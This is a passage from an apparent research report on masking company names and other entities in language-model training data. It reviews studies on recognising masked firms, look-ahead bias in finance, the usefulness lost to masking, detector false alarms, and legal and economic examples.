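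Masked names in a text can be easy for an outsider to identify even if the text teaches a model little about the institution. The outsider has all the clues in one document and can compare them with a map or a register, while the model is trained on clues spread across separate documents, with little to connect them, perhaps, if the placeholders change each time.

That protection is weakest for famous institutions. If hundreds of articles refer to "the bank whose collapse brought down the government", the phrase works like a consistent pseudonym, and the model can learn to associate facts with it. A developer could search the filtered corpus for distinctive descriptions that recur and replace those with vaguer ones first.

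Wen and Li's results give a rough idea of how much a model would lose if it could search the web but didn't remember the names. They checked whether each model searched for the right name before or after a search result contained it. In 22.4 percent of all interviews, the open model Kimi K3 searched for the name before any result contained it. In another 19.1 percent, the name appeared in the results first. When rerun without web search, Kimi K3 still identified 81 percent of the people in the first group but only 25 percent of those in the second. A filter that erased its memory of these people would probably stop it from identifying most of the first group, but it could still find many of the second by searching.

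## Recognising masked companies

The most direct evidence on whether a filter could hide Corbel Savings Bank comes from finance, where researchers often mask company names before giving text to a language model. Several have tested whether the model could still identify the company, and the success rates ranged from almost zero to 100%.

### Why finance researchers hide names

The usual way to test whether a language model can predict share prices from the news is a backtest, in which the model is given old news and an investor compares its predictions with what the shares did next. But its training data may include the outcome, a problem called look-ahead bias. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a model trained in 2024 that has already learned which way shares moved between 2018 and 2020.

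The bias can affect judgements as well as forecasts. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) imagine a model rating the tone of a 2007 article about housing. The model might call the article negative if it knew about the 2008 crash, but optimistic if it had read nothing written after the article. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa found the bias when models predicted companies' risks from earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. Some of the models' answers mentioned COVID-19 as a risk even though the calls took place before the pandemic.

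Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training is unreliable. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o in its system prompt (its standing instructions) to use nothing from after 2010. It still answered questions about whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5 percent in later quarters, and 98 percent of those answers were correct. When they repeated the instruction in the user's message, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters, but nobody could tell whether it had stopped using the later information or was only responding as if it had.

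Many researchers therefore hide the company's identity. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company names in news headlines. More recently, *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) describes masking the company's name, its ticker (the short code for its shares) and the target price in analysts' reports, while leaving the analysts' other forecasts and reasoning in place.

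These researchers mask text so that a model already trained on information about a company won't draw on it. A developer who filters a training corpus wants to keep the model from learning that information at all. Both need text that can't be used to identify the company, so the finance results are a good guide to how identifiable a company remains after masking.

### Rewriting until a second model fails

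The most thorough method in this research is entity neutering, which Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic developed. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, repeated it and set out the steps:

1. A language model replaces identifying terms with placeholders.
2. A separate model tries to name the company and the date. If it fails, the text is finished.
3. If it succeeds, the first model paraphrases the text to remove recognisable wording.
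4. The separate model tries again. If it still succeeds, a new round begins with instructions to mask more aggressively.

The tester succeeds if its guess closely resembles the company's real name or if the date it guesses is within seven days of the correct one. After three rounds, the software keeps the latest version even if the tester can still identify the company.

After Engelberg and colleagues applied their method to more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other language models identified the company no more often than they would by chance.

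Wu and colleagues compared neutering with ordinary masking on earnings calls, which averaged about 9,500 tokens. After a standard tagger had replaced every name, date and number it found, GPT-4o-mini still named the company in 66.9 percent of calls, compared with 9.0 percent after neutering. The tagger had replaced about 19 percent of the text, while placeholders made up about 12 percent of the neutered version. These two shares aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that which words are removed matters more than how many, since the tagger's replacements included words such as "today".

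Part of the 66.9 percent may be due to names that the tagger missed. Executives mention their company many times in a call, and one unmasked mention is enough to identify it.

The 9.0 percent figure probably understates how often masked companies can be recognised. Neutering stops when the model testing the text can no longer identify the company, so a low score from that model, or a similar one, is partly a result of the procedure. Engelberg and colleagues' checks with other models are stronger evidence, but a developer would want to test the result with the most knowledgeable model available.

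Neutering a training corpus also takes a lot of computation. Reading or writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Masking a document means reading it and writing it out again, and testing it means reading the result. Even a document that passes its first test therefore takes about as much computation as training the masking model on it, and one that goes through all three rounds takes about six times that.

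A small masking model would make this practical. GPT-4o-mini has about 8 billion parameters, according to industry estimates. If a model of that size neutered the corpus for a 70-billion-parameter model, it would add about 11 percent to the training computation if every document passed on the first round, and about 70 percent if every document needed three rounds. A developer could also neuter only the documents about the most important institutions.

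### Results that seem to conflict

In three other studies, recognition ranged from almost none to perfect. Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied neutering to earnings calls from 2006 to 2023 and asked GPT-4o to name the companies. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, masked recent news about companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, built a test of AI trading agents that hides dates and the tickers of 300 Chinese companies.

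| Study | Masked material | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engelberg and colleagues | News articles | Name the company | About chance |
| Wu and colleagues | Earnings calls | Name the company | 9% |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Earnings calls | Name the company | 85–100% for seven famous companies, 31–66% for others |
| Dehkordi and colleagues | Company news, with financial figures | Pick the company from four | 62–74% for commercial models, 32% for an open model |
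| Zhu and colleagues | Share prices and trading volumes | Name the company and the date | At most 1.5% |

Different recognisers may explain the conflict between the second and third rows, which looks hardest to reconcile because both studies neutered the same kind of text. GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o-mini and probably stores more information about companies. The calls it was tested on also came from the period its training data covered, so that data may have included some of the original transcripts. Wu and colleagues mainly used calls from after their model's training data ended.

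The masking probably differed in strength too. GPT-4o named Apple in all of Apple's 74 masked calls, so those transcripts would almost certainly have failed a test that used GPT-4o to check the masking. And Wu and colleagues drew their calls from about 3,000 US companies, most far less famous than Apple.

### Long texts and famous companies

Lopez-Lira and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they varied both the length of the text and the size of the company while using the same recogniser. The seven technology companies in the table below are Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla.

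| Masked text | Famous or very large companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| A whole earnings call | 94% (the seven technology companies) | 31% (smallest third) |
| A month of headlines, at least ten | 70% (the same seven) | 9% (smallest tenth) |
| A single headline | 7.5% (largest tenth) | 0.6% (smallest tenth) |

The 94 percent combines the results for all seven companies. GPT-4o recognised Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time, and did worst on Amazon, at 85 percent.

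The more a text contains, the more clues there are to narrow down the candidates. One transcript from the furniture company Ethan Allen had its names, numbers, places and dates removed, but it still mentioned wholesale backlogs, a retail division, a large order delayed at the customer's request, and "design centers", the company's name for its shops. GPT-4o named Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018.

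A single masked headline is usually too generic to identify the company. An announcement that an executive has sold shares, for example, looks much the same whichever company it concerns. GPT-4o named the right company for 7.5 percent of headlines about the largest companies. This was five times the rate of random guessing within the group, but barely above the 7.0 percent it would have scored by always naming the company with the most headlines. Engelberg and colleagues' result for news articles is therefore consistent with the high rates for earnings calls.

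Dates were harder to recover than names. GPT-4o gave the right quarter and year for 93 percent of Apple's calls but for at most 7 percent of calls from each of the other six companies. Apple may be unusual because its executives talk about product launches that are easy to date. This suggests that masking "March 2024" might hide the date of Corbel's emergency credit line even from a model that had recognised the bank.

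Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tried reducing headlines to what they call economic logic. GPT-4o rewrote "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" to say that the firm could gain revenue by reaching new consumers in Mexico, and a second step masked the remaining specifics. GPT-4o then identified the company from 46 percent of the sentences about Apple, but only 0.6 percent of those about Nvidia.

Much of the Apple figure may come from a habit of answering "Apple" when unsure, which would produce high accuracy on Apple and low accuracy on the other companies. GPT-4o's accuracy averaged about 19 percent across the seven companies, compared with the 14 percent it would have averaged by giving the same one of the seven names every time. Its guesses about industry show a similar pattern. Choosing among five industry groups, GPT-4o classified 62 percent of consumer companies correctly but did no better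 than about chance on the other four groups.

This is fairly encouraging for entity filtering, because such sentences preserve the general economics that the filter is meant to keep. Lopez-Lira and colleagues are more pessimistic because they want to forecast share prices. They note that "a company reported weak demand" identifies nobody but is little use for forecasting, whereas a smartphone maker with weak demand in China in late 2018 is obviously Apple. An entity filter can accept the vaguer version more often, since a model can learn how weak demand affects profits without knowing which company it was.

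### Figures without words

Dehkordi and colleagues replaced each company's name with "the company", its managers with "an executive" and dates with phrases such as "recently". They removed share prices and price movements, but kept earnings, revenue and companies' own forecasts, because those figures were the news. A separate program found names, tickers or dates left in less than half a percent of the texts, so missed names had little to do with the models' success.

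The researchers suggest that a drug approval, a number of stores or a range of forecast earnings can point to one company. They did not test the same news with the figures removed, so it is hard to tell how much the figures contributed. The earnings calls show that a model can recognise a company without figures, since neutering had masked the numbers there.

The trading study instead removed words, leaving its agents only share prices, trading volumes and measures calculated from them. It replaced dates with day numbers and tickers with labels such as "asset_0042", which changed only between runs. To test the masking, Zhu and colleagues gave ten AI models 200 samples of this material, each for one stock on one day. The best models named the right stock first in 3.0 percent of cases, and the best result for including it among five guesses was 10.2 percent. No model exceeded 1.5 percent when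 it also had to give the date to within seven trading days.

Random guessing would have scored 0.3 percent for the first guess and 1.4 percent for five guesses, so the models did recover some information about the companies' identities. Some of it may have come from each company's stock market section, which the researchers left visible because trading rules differ between sections. Knowing the section would shorten the list of 300.

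Masking the tickers also changed what the agents wrote. With real tickers, one model justified buying Kweichow Moutai, a distiller, by calling it a "liquor leader", although nothing in its data mentioned liquor. With masked tickers, it discussed only returns, volatility and rankings. When given no market data, it traded if it could see the real tickers and kept its money in cash if they were masked.

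Models can sometimes recall a company's figures when given its name. GPT-4o gave Meta's month-end share price with an average error of 0.4 percent, according to Lopez-Lira and colleagues. The two studies used different models and stock markets, but together they suggest that a model may easily recall a figure from a company's name but have difficulty identifying the company from a figure. If so, an account number left in a masked text would seldom enable a model to identify the bank.

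Zhu and colleagues kept the underlying figures real, so an outsider with a database of past share prices could probably match a masked history to its company in seconds. Someone with a leaked list of account numbers could likewise match Corbel's. The 1.5 percent measures what ten models could do from memory, not the risk from a person with records to search.

### Choosing from four companies

The models that Dehkordi and colleagues tested return probabilities for preset answers instead of writing text, so the researchers had to give them a list of candidates. For each of 400 masked texts, a model chose among the real company and three others from the same industry and size group, all matched for how much news they usually attracted. The matching reduced from 36 to 28 percent the score a model could get by picking the company most often in the news. The study uses 28 percent as its baseline.

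Picking from four is much easier than naming a company out of thousands. A simple correction assumes that a model either recognises the company or guesses at the baseline rate:

share recognised = (accuracy − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28)

This gives about 64 percent for the best commercial model, 47 percent for the weakest, and 6 percent for the open model, Laya. The models could probably name the company unaided less often than this. A model might rule out three candidates by inferring that the company sells medicines and not medical equipment, without being able to name it.

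The right test depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone who wants to know which of Ostmere's few large lenders received the emergency credit line already has a short list. For that person, accuracy on the easier test, with four candidates, is more relevant, and an open-ended test that found no recognition would understate the risk.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues caution more generally that a model that cannot name a company in response to one prompt may still do so in response to another. The prompt can make a large difference to what a model recalls. GPT-4o's average error in recalling Apple's share price fell from 36 to 6 percent when the prompt included the previous two months' prices.

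### What the recogniser already knew

A model might identify the company in a masked article because it memorised the original, or because its training data included enough about the company for it to recognise the company in news outside that data. The second seems to explain much of the recognition in these studies. GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, identified the company behind 21 percent of the monthly groups of headlines from before then and 29 percent of those from afterwards, though there were only 133 later groups.

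Single headlines show a similar pattern for the largest companies. GPT-4o's success rate hardly changed, with 7.5 percent recognised before the training data ended and 6.9 percent after. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o showed little ability to recognise the later headlines, since random guessing would have done as well. But the success rate of random guessing had risen from 1.4 to 7.1 percent, mainly because the later sample contained only 14 of these companies instead of 71.

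A lack of knowledge about the companies could also explain Laya's poor result. Laya is an open model built on ModernBERT-large, a fairly small text encoder. It scored 32 percent against a baseline of 28, and with 400 texts, a gap that small could be chance. A small model stores fewer facts about companies than a large one, but it may also be worse at using the clues in the text. Laya's score therefore does not establish how a highly capable model would do without those facts.

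A model may recognise a company without recalling what happened to it. When Dehkordi and colleagues gave the real names to the model that best recognised masked companies, its predictions of share prices barely improved. The commercial models were released in October 2026, after all the events in the study, and their developers have not disclosed the training data, so it may include news of those events. The researchers therefore plan a further test on news published after the models' release.

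All these recognisers had encountered text that described the companies by name. GPT-4o could recognise Ethan Allen from a few business details because its training data connected similar details to the words "Ethan Allen". A model trained on text from which a filter had removed every mention of the company would lack this connection.

The high recognition rates are therefore better evidence about what people outside the training process could do than about the filtered model. They imply that someone who obtained the filtered corpus could use an ordinary model to restore many of the names, especially in long documents about famous companies. The earnings-call rates came from two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so a current model would probably recover more.

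Some finance researchers already keep unwanted knowledge out of the training data itself. At the American Finance Association session *Generative AI and Machine Learning* (January 2026), He and colleagues presented work on models trained only on text available up to a given date. Such a model has no information about how later events turned out, even if it recognises the company. It still learns the names of companies that existed before the date, so it resembles an entity-filtered model only for companies founded afterwards.

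A developer could adapt the four-candidate test for a model that knows no names. The model would read one masked article about Corbel and then pick the article about the same bank from four others, three of which are about similar banks. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. A model could beat that without having learned anything about Corbel, because two articles about the same credit line resemble each other. The developer would therefore choose articles about different events and compare the result with that of an equally capable model whose training data contained nothing about Corbel. If the filtered model did clearly better, it would have learned to recognise the bank without learning its name.

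## What filtering costs in usefulness

A filter can make a model less useful in three ways. The model loses useful facts. It may interpret text less accurately, because names and figures give context for the words around them. And false alarms remove material that should have stayed, such as a drug dose that the detector mistook for a date.

### Lost facts

The filter is meant to remove some facts, but a filter that removes every name also removes harmless facts about the same institutions. The model that Cohen and colleagues trained on masked text lost about nine tenths of its factual recall. A student could not use a similar model to find out which body supervises banks in Ostmere, or when Corbel Savings Bank opened, unless someone supplied a document containing the answer. Limited memory language models avoid much of this loss, but only while their database is connected.

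The same masked training made models better at using documents. Cohen and colleagues gave their models the relevant text along with each question, after fine-tuning them on each kind of task. These are the scores, in percent, for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens:

| Task | Ordinary training | Masked training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 49.8 | 56.7 |
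| Answering real users' search questions | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| Checking a claim against evidence | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| Spotting answers that the evidence does not support | 70.4 | 80.3 |

Cohen and colleagues think that a model with few stored facts learns to rely on the text it is given. They also trained models on text disrupted in other ways, such as masking random tokens or shuffling the names. These models improved only slightly, so the benefit seems to come from removing names in particular.

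This result may not carry over to large models. Developers now train on hundreds of times more text than the study used, and ordinary models of that size already read well. The researchers also masked names in the tests, but people using an entity-filtered model would type real names, which it would seldom have seen in training.

### Masked earnings calls

The most detailed evidence on understanding comes from Wu and colleagues, who measured how much worse a model judges a company from masked text. They had GPT-4o-mini read 2,488 earnings calls and estimate how likely S&P was to downgrade each company's credit rating within a year. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes.

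When the model read the original calls, a company whose estimate was one standard deviation higher was 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. The difference was 4.7 points when a tagger had masked the calls and 4.9 points when the researchers had used entity neutering. Wu and colleagues found that adding the estimate from the masked call did not detectably improve predictions that already used the estimate from the original call.

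They then had the tagger leave one kind of detail in place and mask the rest:

| What the model read | Increase in downgrade risk |
|---|---|
| The original call | 6.1 points |
| Only numbers and dates left in | 5.8 points |
| Only people and organisations left in | 5.8 points |
| Only other names, such as products and laws, left in | 5.1 points |
| Only places left in | 4.9 points |
| Everything masked | 4.7 points |

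Numbers and the names of people and organisations therefore carried most of the useful information. Much of that information overlapped, since restoring either kind alone recovered most of what masking had removed. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs, which suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest careful cost control at a highly profitable technology company. The two announcements read the same when the name and the number are masked.

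To find out how the model's judgement had changed, the researchers asked it to score ten factors that S&P considers, such as liquidity and competitive position, and to quote the passage that best supported each score. Masking could cause the model to lose a piece of evidence or replace it with a weaker one, or to draw a different conclusion from the same passage.

Masking reduced the number of quotations by less than 4 percent but changed many of them. On competitive position, the model chose the same passage only 34 percent of the time after the tagger masked the call. Masking also made the model's ratings more pessimistic. When the model still had evidence about a company's cash flow or liquidity, it rated the risk three to four points higher on average.

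Wu and colleagues divided the loss between the two causes by building hybrid scores. One hybrid used the evidence from the masked call but kept the original reading of any passage that both versions quoted. The other kept the original evidence but used the new reading. They measured how much of the variation in downgrades each score explained, written R², and calculated

loss from missing evidence = ½ × [(R²original − R²new evidence) + (R²new reading − R²masked)]

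The first bracket is the effect of changing the evidence before changing how the model reads it, and the second is the effect of changing the evidence afterwards. With either method of masking, missing evidence accounted for about 41 percent of the loss and changed reading for about 59 percent. Most of the loss therefore came from passages that the model could still find but interpreted less well.

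The pattern held for two other OpenAI models, for short news headlines, and for predictions of share returns, investment and sales growth.

These results are for a trained model reading masked text, whereas an entity filter masks the text that a model learns from. A filtered model could read a real earnings call with every name and figure in place, and would lack only background knowledge about the companies and people named. The closest match in the table is probably the version with only numbers left in, where the model could follow the finances but could not tell whose they were. That version lost 0.3 of the 6.1 points, which suggests that not recognising a company would do little harm when the document is long and detailed. But GPT-4o-mini had learned finance from ordinary text, and a filtered model might have learned it less well.

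### Which tasks suffer

Masking has little effect on performance in many tasks but reduces it sharply in others. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on original and masked versions of eleven benchmarks. Software replaced names with numbered labels, then restored the names in the models' answers. Scores typically fell by less than five percentage points on tests of school science, common sense and following instructions, but they fell by 22 to 47 points on a test of answering questions from retrieved documents.

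That collapse contrasts with the gains Cohen and colleagues found when they supplied evidence. Part of the difference may be that Deußer and colleagues used models trained on ordinary text, which rarely contains labels like these. Telling one of the models that its text was anonymised did not noticeably help.

Masking lowered the scores of the most capable models the most. Deußer and colleagues infer that such models rely more on knowing the entities. These models may also have lost more because their scores started higher, since the weakest model had scored zero on two of the benchmarks before any masking.

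*The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (Pal, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) reports that the damage depended heavily on which details a task needed. In one type of puzzle, seven people repeatedly swap objects, and the model has to work out who has what. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved all of these puzzles in their original form, but only 4.8 percent after the researchers replaced every name with the same label. When they restored the names but kept places, organisations and dates masked, it solved 93 percent.

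The puzzle became almost impossible because the seven people in it could no longer be told apart. Numbered labels would have kept them distinct, and Deußer and colleagues also found that consistent replacements worked much better than a single mark. This supports using numbered placeholders in training text.

### Training on scrubbed text

Pal and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models, BART and GPT-2, on original and redacted text. The redacted models took redacted versions of the tests. The scores are percentages:

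| Task | BART, original | BART, redacted | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Sorting EU laws by subject | 66.3 | 66.3 | 64.1 | 62.1 |
| Deciding whether two questions mean the same | 90.4 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 74.9 | 57.7 | 55.8 | 48.7 |

Scores fell sharply only on the last task, and redacting the training text seems to have caused little of the drop. BART scored 60.2 when it was trained on original text and only the test was redacted. Redacting the training text as well lowered the score by another 2.5 points. For GPT-2, it made no difference.

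An entity filter would produce the opposite combination, a model trained on redacted text and then used on ordinary text. Pal and colleagues left that combination out because they couldn't think of a practical use for it.

Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test on hospital records, reported in *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*. They continued pretraining a general Swedish model on more than two million patient records. For one version, they replaced every name, date, place and other identifier that their detector found with a realistic substitute. For another, they deleted every sentence containing a detected identifier, which removed about 19 percent of the text.

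Neither version did discernibly worse overall than a model trained on the original records, across six tasks such as assigning diagnosis codes and recognising harmful reactions to drugs. The one clear exception was finding personal details, where the model trained without the deleted sentences did worse, as one would expect.

*End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024) describes experiments that used pseudonyms in the fine-tuning data as well. Across 300 trained models and 150 statistical comparisons, no model trained entirely on real data significantly outperformed one whose medical training text was all pseudonymized.

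These are the most encouraging results for filtering, but hospital records are an easy case. Identifiers make up only about 1.6 percent of the words in them, whereas the tagger that Wu and colleagues used marked 19 percent of the text of earnings calls. Removing a patient's name also loses almost no information about the illness, while removing a company's name loses a great deal about its business. The Swedish substitutes preserved useful information too, because the software moved dates by a week or two and usually replaced a town with another in the same county. The models had also already learned Swedish from ordinary text, so the experiments did not test what would happen if a developer masked everything from the start.

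### A model that writes placeholders

Scrubbing can also teach a model to write the placeholders. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added invented personal details to medical and legal conversations, then fine-tuned models on them. In a typical conversation, someone describes their symptoms, then asks for a list of nearby hospitals or an email to their doctor that includes their date of birth.

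The researchers used Presidio to scrub a copy of the conversations and trained models on that copy too. By the usual measures, scrubbing made the models only slightly worse. Perplexity rose from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical conversations and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal ones. Lukas and colleagues had also found that scrubbing makes a model worse at predicting text.

Filtering reduced usefulness much more on requests that needed personal details. The scrubbed model gave usable answers to 64.3 percent of the medical requests and 84.8 percent of the legal ones, while the ordinary model did so for all of them. The scrubbed model's other answers contained labels such as PERSON, even though the conversation or an attached document had supplied the real detail. Furukawa and Oprea counted any answer without a leftover label as usable, so some usable answers may still have contained the wrong name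 or date.

An employee of Corbel who asked a filtered model for a letter to Ingrid Pask might get one addressed to [PERSON 1]. The developer could probably prevent this by setting the loss weight to zero for every placeholder, so that training never rewards the model for writing one. Using pseudonyms instead of placeholders would also avoid the problem, because the model would still learn to write ordinary names.

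### When masking improves results

Knowing a name can also mislead a model, which Glasserman and Lin call the distraction effect. Their example is the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which is neither good nor bad news. A model that associates Google with success may still call it good.

One study had GPT-3.5 rate headlines as good or bad for a company's shares, then simulated buying the shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. For headlines from the period covered by the model's training data, the trades earned more when the company's name and products were masked. The researchers had expected the original headlines to earn more because of look-ahead bias, in which the model already knows how the shares moved. Masking helped most for large companies, which the model knew most about.

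For later headlines, the difference was no longer statistically significant overall, though masking may still have helped slightly with the largest companies. Glasserman and Lin conclude that most of the distraction came from knowing how companies had fared after the headline appeared.

This finding conflicts less with Wu and colleagues' results than it seems to. Glasserman and Lin left the figures in the headlines, and Wu and colleagues' main results come from texts written after the model's training data ended, so knowledge of later events could not distract it. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Wu and colleagues also tested calls from the year before that date, and the model still predicted better from the original versions. The finding suggests that an entity filter could have a modest benefit, since a model that knew nothing about Corbel's reputation might judge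 a report about the bank more fairly.

Deußer and colleagues found something similar on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. All five models did at least as well when the names were masked. The researchers suggest that names can lead a model to make false associations.

Masking also improved a support system at AFIR, the Romanian agency that finances rural investment. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant that searches 15,073 resolved support tickets and drafts replies for technicians, including commands to correct a database. Before masking, the assistant sometimes copied a previous applicant's details into a new command. After the agency replaced identifiers in the tickets with labels such as `<id>`, the assistant produced templates for the technician to fill in and passed 23 of 27 checks, up from 20.

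Three extra passes are weak evidence, especially since a configuration error cut off the start of long prompts during both tests. But the explanation makes sense. The habit of writing placeholders helped technicians who wanted a template but was a nuisance to Furukawa and Oprea's imaginary patients, who wanted a finished email.

### False alarms

The Romanian system also shows that a filter can damage ordinary text without anyone noticing. The software built a list of technicians' usernames by collecting words from places in the system's logs where usernames normally appear. Two common Romanian words got onto the list because they were labels in those logs. For eleven days, the system masked both words everywhere, which degraded about 3,000 of its roughly 25,000 passages. Nobody noticed the mistake until a damaged passage turned up in a search.

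Mușetoiu fixed the list and added a rule that treats any supposed username found in more than 1,000 tickets as an ordinary word. The agency could then reprocess its tickets. A developer who discovered such a mistake after pretraining would have to retrain the model or accept the damage, so it would be worth having people read samples of the filtered corpus before training. The frequency rule would not suit an entity filter, because the name of a large bank also appears very often.

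The amount of useful text lost depends mainly on precision. If targets make up a share d of the text, and the detector has recall r and precision p, then

share of text wrongly masked ≈ d × r × (1 − p) / p

In the Swedish hospital records, d is 1.57 percent. If recall is 90 percent, a detector with 90 percent precision would wrongly mask about 0.16 percent of the text, and one with 50 percent precision would wrongly mask about 1.4 percent.

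Real detectors can do far worse than that on some kinds of detail. In Furukawa and Oprea's conversations, Presidio found every date of birth, but its precision on dates was 13 percent. It also masked postal codes and quantities of medication. If a detector had that precision on every kind of detail in the hospital records, it would wrongly mask about 9.5 percent of the text. A model trained on the result might learn which drug treats a disease but not the dose.

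Models can tolerate a moderate number of random errors. About 15 percent of the items that Vakili and colleagues replaced as places in 2022 were not places, with no visible effect on the results. But their 2024 paper cites earlier work in which detectors tuned for high recall, with lower precision as a result, eventually did harm. An entity filter would need high recall, so it would face this problem.

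Errors do more damage when they repeatedly affect the same important word. Vakili and colleagues discuss diseases named after doctors, such as Alzheimer's, which a detector can mistake for a patient's name. Economics has many such terms. The Phillips curve relates inflation to unemployment, the Taylor rule suggests where a central bank should set interest rates, and the Basel rules on bank capital are named after a Swiss city.

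Placeholders that reset for each document would make this worse. The Phillips curve might appear as the "[PERSON 4] curve" in one textbook and the "[PERSON 2] curve" in another, and a model would have no way to connect the two. The reset that prevents a model from building up a profile of Corbel would also prevent it from building up an understanding of the Phillips curve. A developer can protect such terms with a list of exceptions, which is easy to compile from a textbook's index.

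Glasserman and Lin judged a standard tagger too crude even for headlines. It often missed companies and removed important content, so they wrote their own software to search for each company's known name and products.

### Law without case names

A list of exceptions is harder to write for law, because lawyers name rules after the cases that established them. Here is a short account of one such rule:

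> In *Chevron* (1984), the US Supreme Court told judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means.

With the names and dates masked, it becomes:

> In [CASE 1] ([DATE 1]), [COURT 1] told judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In [CASE 2] ([DATE 2]), it overruled [CASE 1]. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means.

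The doctrine survives here because one passage contains both cases, but most legal documents do not explain the whole history. Forty years of rulings apply the first rule, and far fewer recent ones apply the second. Without case names, dates or courts, a model would be trained on two contradictory sets of documents with no indication of which came later. It might well give the older rule because that rule appears more often. It would mix up rulings from different countries in the same way.

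In July 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, began replacing the names of private individuals with initials. Oliver (2023) had pointed out at the time that this would make cases harder for courts, lawyers and students to find, identify and remember. Since January 2023, the court has given new anonymised cases fictional names so that people can refer to them more easily, according to its *Anonymised references for preliminary rulings lodged from 1 January 2023* (2023). A computer makes up the names by splitting words into syllables and recombining them at random.

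Lawyers can therefore manage without the parties' real names, as long as each case has a distinctive name and keeps it. The court replaces fewer names than an entity filter might. It invents names for disputes between individuals, and for disputes between individuals and organisations whose names are not distinctive, so a case against a well-known company can keep the company's name.

For training data, this suggests treating the names of court cases differently from the names of companies. A developer could give each case one pseudonym throughout the corpus, so that a model could learn how later rulings changed the doctrine, but change each company's pseudonym from document to document. The software would have to tell whether "Chevron" means the decision or the oil company. Legal citations follow fixed formats, which would help, but judges often refer to a case by a single word.

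### Economics without named crises

Economists teach much of their subject through particular events. This passage describes a British bank run:

In 2007, Britain insured only the first £2,000 of a bank deposit in full. That September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and depositors queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The queues ended after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

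A filter that replaced every name, date and amount would produce:

> In [DATE 1], [COUNTRY 1] insured only the first [AMOUNT 1] of a bank deposit in full. On [DATE 2], [ORGANISATION 1] reported that [ORGANISATION 2] had asked [ORGANISATION 3] for emergency support, and depositors queued outside [ORGANISATION 2]'s branches to withdraw their savings. The queues ended after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

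This version loses some of the economics. With the amount gone, a reader cannot tell that most people's savings were only partly insured, which gave them a good reason to queue. Nor is it clear that the third organisation is a central bank, although lending to banks in an emergency is one of a central bank's main jobs. Generalising the details works better:

> A country insured only very small bank deposits in full. A broadcaster reported that a mortgage lender had asked the central bank for emergency support, and depositors queued outside the lender's branches to withdraw their savings. The queues ended after the government guaranteed the deposits.

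The filtered paragraph keeps almost all of the theory, and a student could learn from it why deposit insurance matters. The losses appear only when a model is trained on many such paragraphs. Other articles explain that Northern Rock depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets, and that the government took it over in 2008. Without the name, a model cannot connect how the bank raised money with what happened to it.

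Removing names may also make one event look like many. Newspapers published thousands of articles about the run on Northern Rock. If each described an unnamed lender in an unnamed country, they would look like reports of thousands of separate bank runs. A model trained on them could greatly overestimate how common runs are, and give bad advice to someone deciding whether their savings were safe. Deduplication would remove reprints but leave separately written articles about the same run.

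A developer can avoid most of this loss by removing fewer names. Nothing in the original passage would help anyone rob or disrupt a bank today, so a filter that tested each fact for its usefulness to an attacker would keep it. Such a filter would also keep *Chevron*, the Phillips curve and nearly every crisis in an economics textbook.

It is harder to decide whether to filter recent events. Corbel's emergency credit line would make a good example for a lecture on bank runs, but while the bank is still weak, the same information could help someone start one. The developer could leave it out of one model's training data and include it in a later model's, once the bank had recovered or closed.

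## Supplying the missing details after training

A developer who kept mentions of Corbel's emergency credit line out of a model's training data could not stop a user from pasting a news report about it into a conversation. Putting a missing detail in the prompt is the simplest way to supply it. A user can also connect the model to a search engine or database so that it can retrieve the detail, or fine-tune the model on text that contains it.

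Prompts and retrieval leave the model's weights unchanged, so the model can use the detail only while the text is in its context. Fine-tuning stores the detail in the weights, but the user needs either a copy of the weights or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service.

### A model trained without dangerous biology

The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested all of these except a live search engine. They tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. For safety, they measured proxy knowledge, meaning facts that are harmless in themselves but closely related to the dangerous ones.

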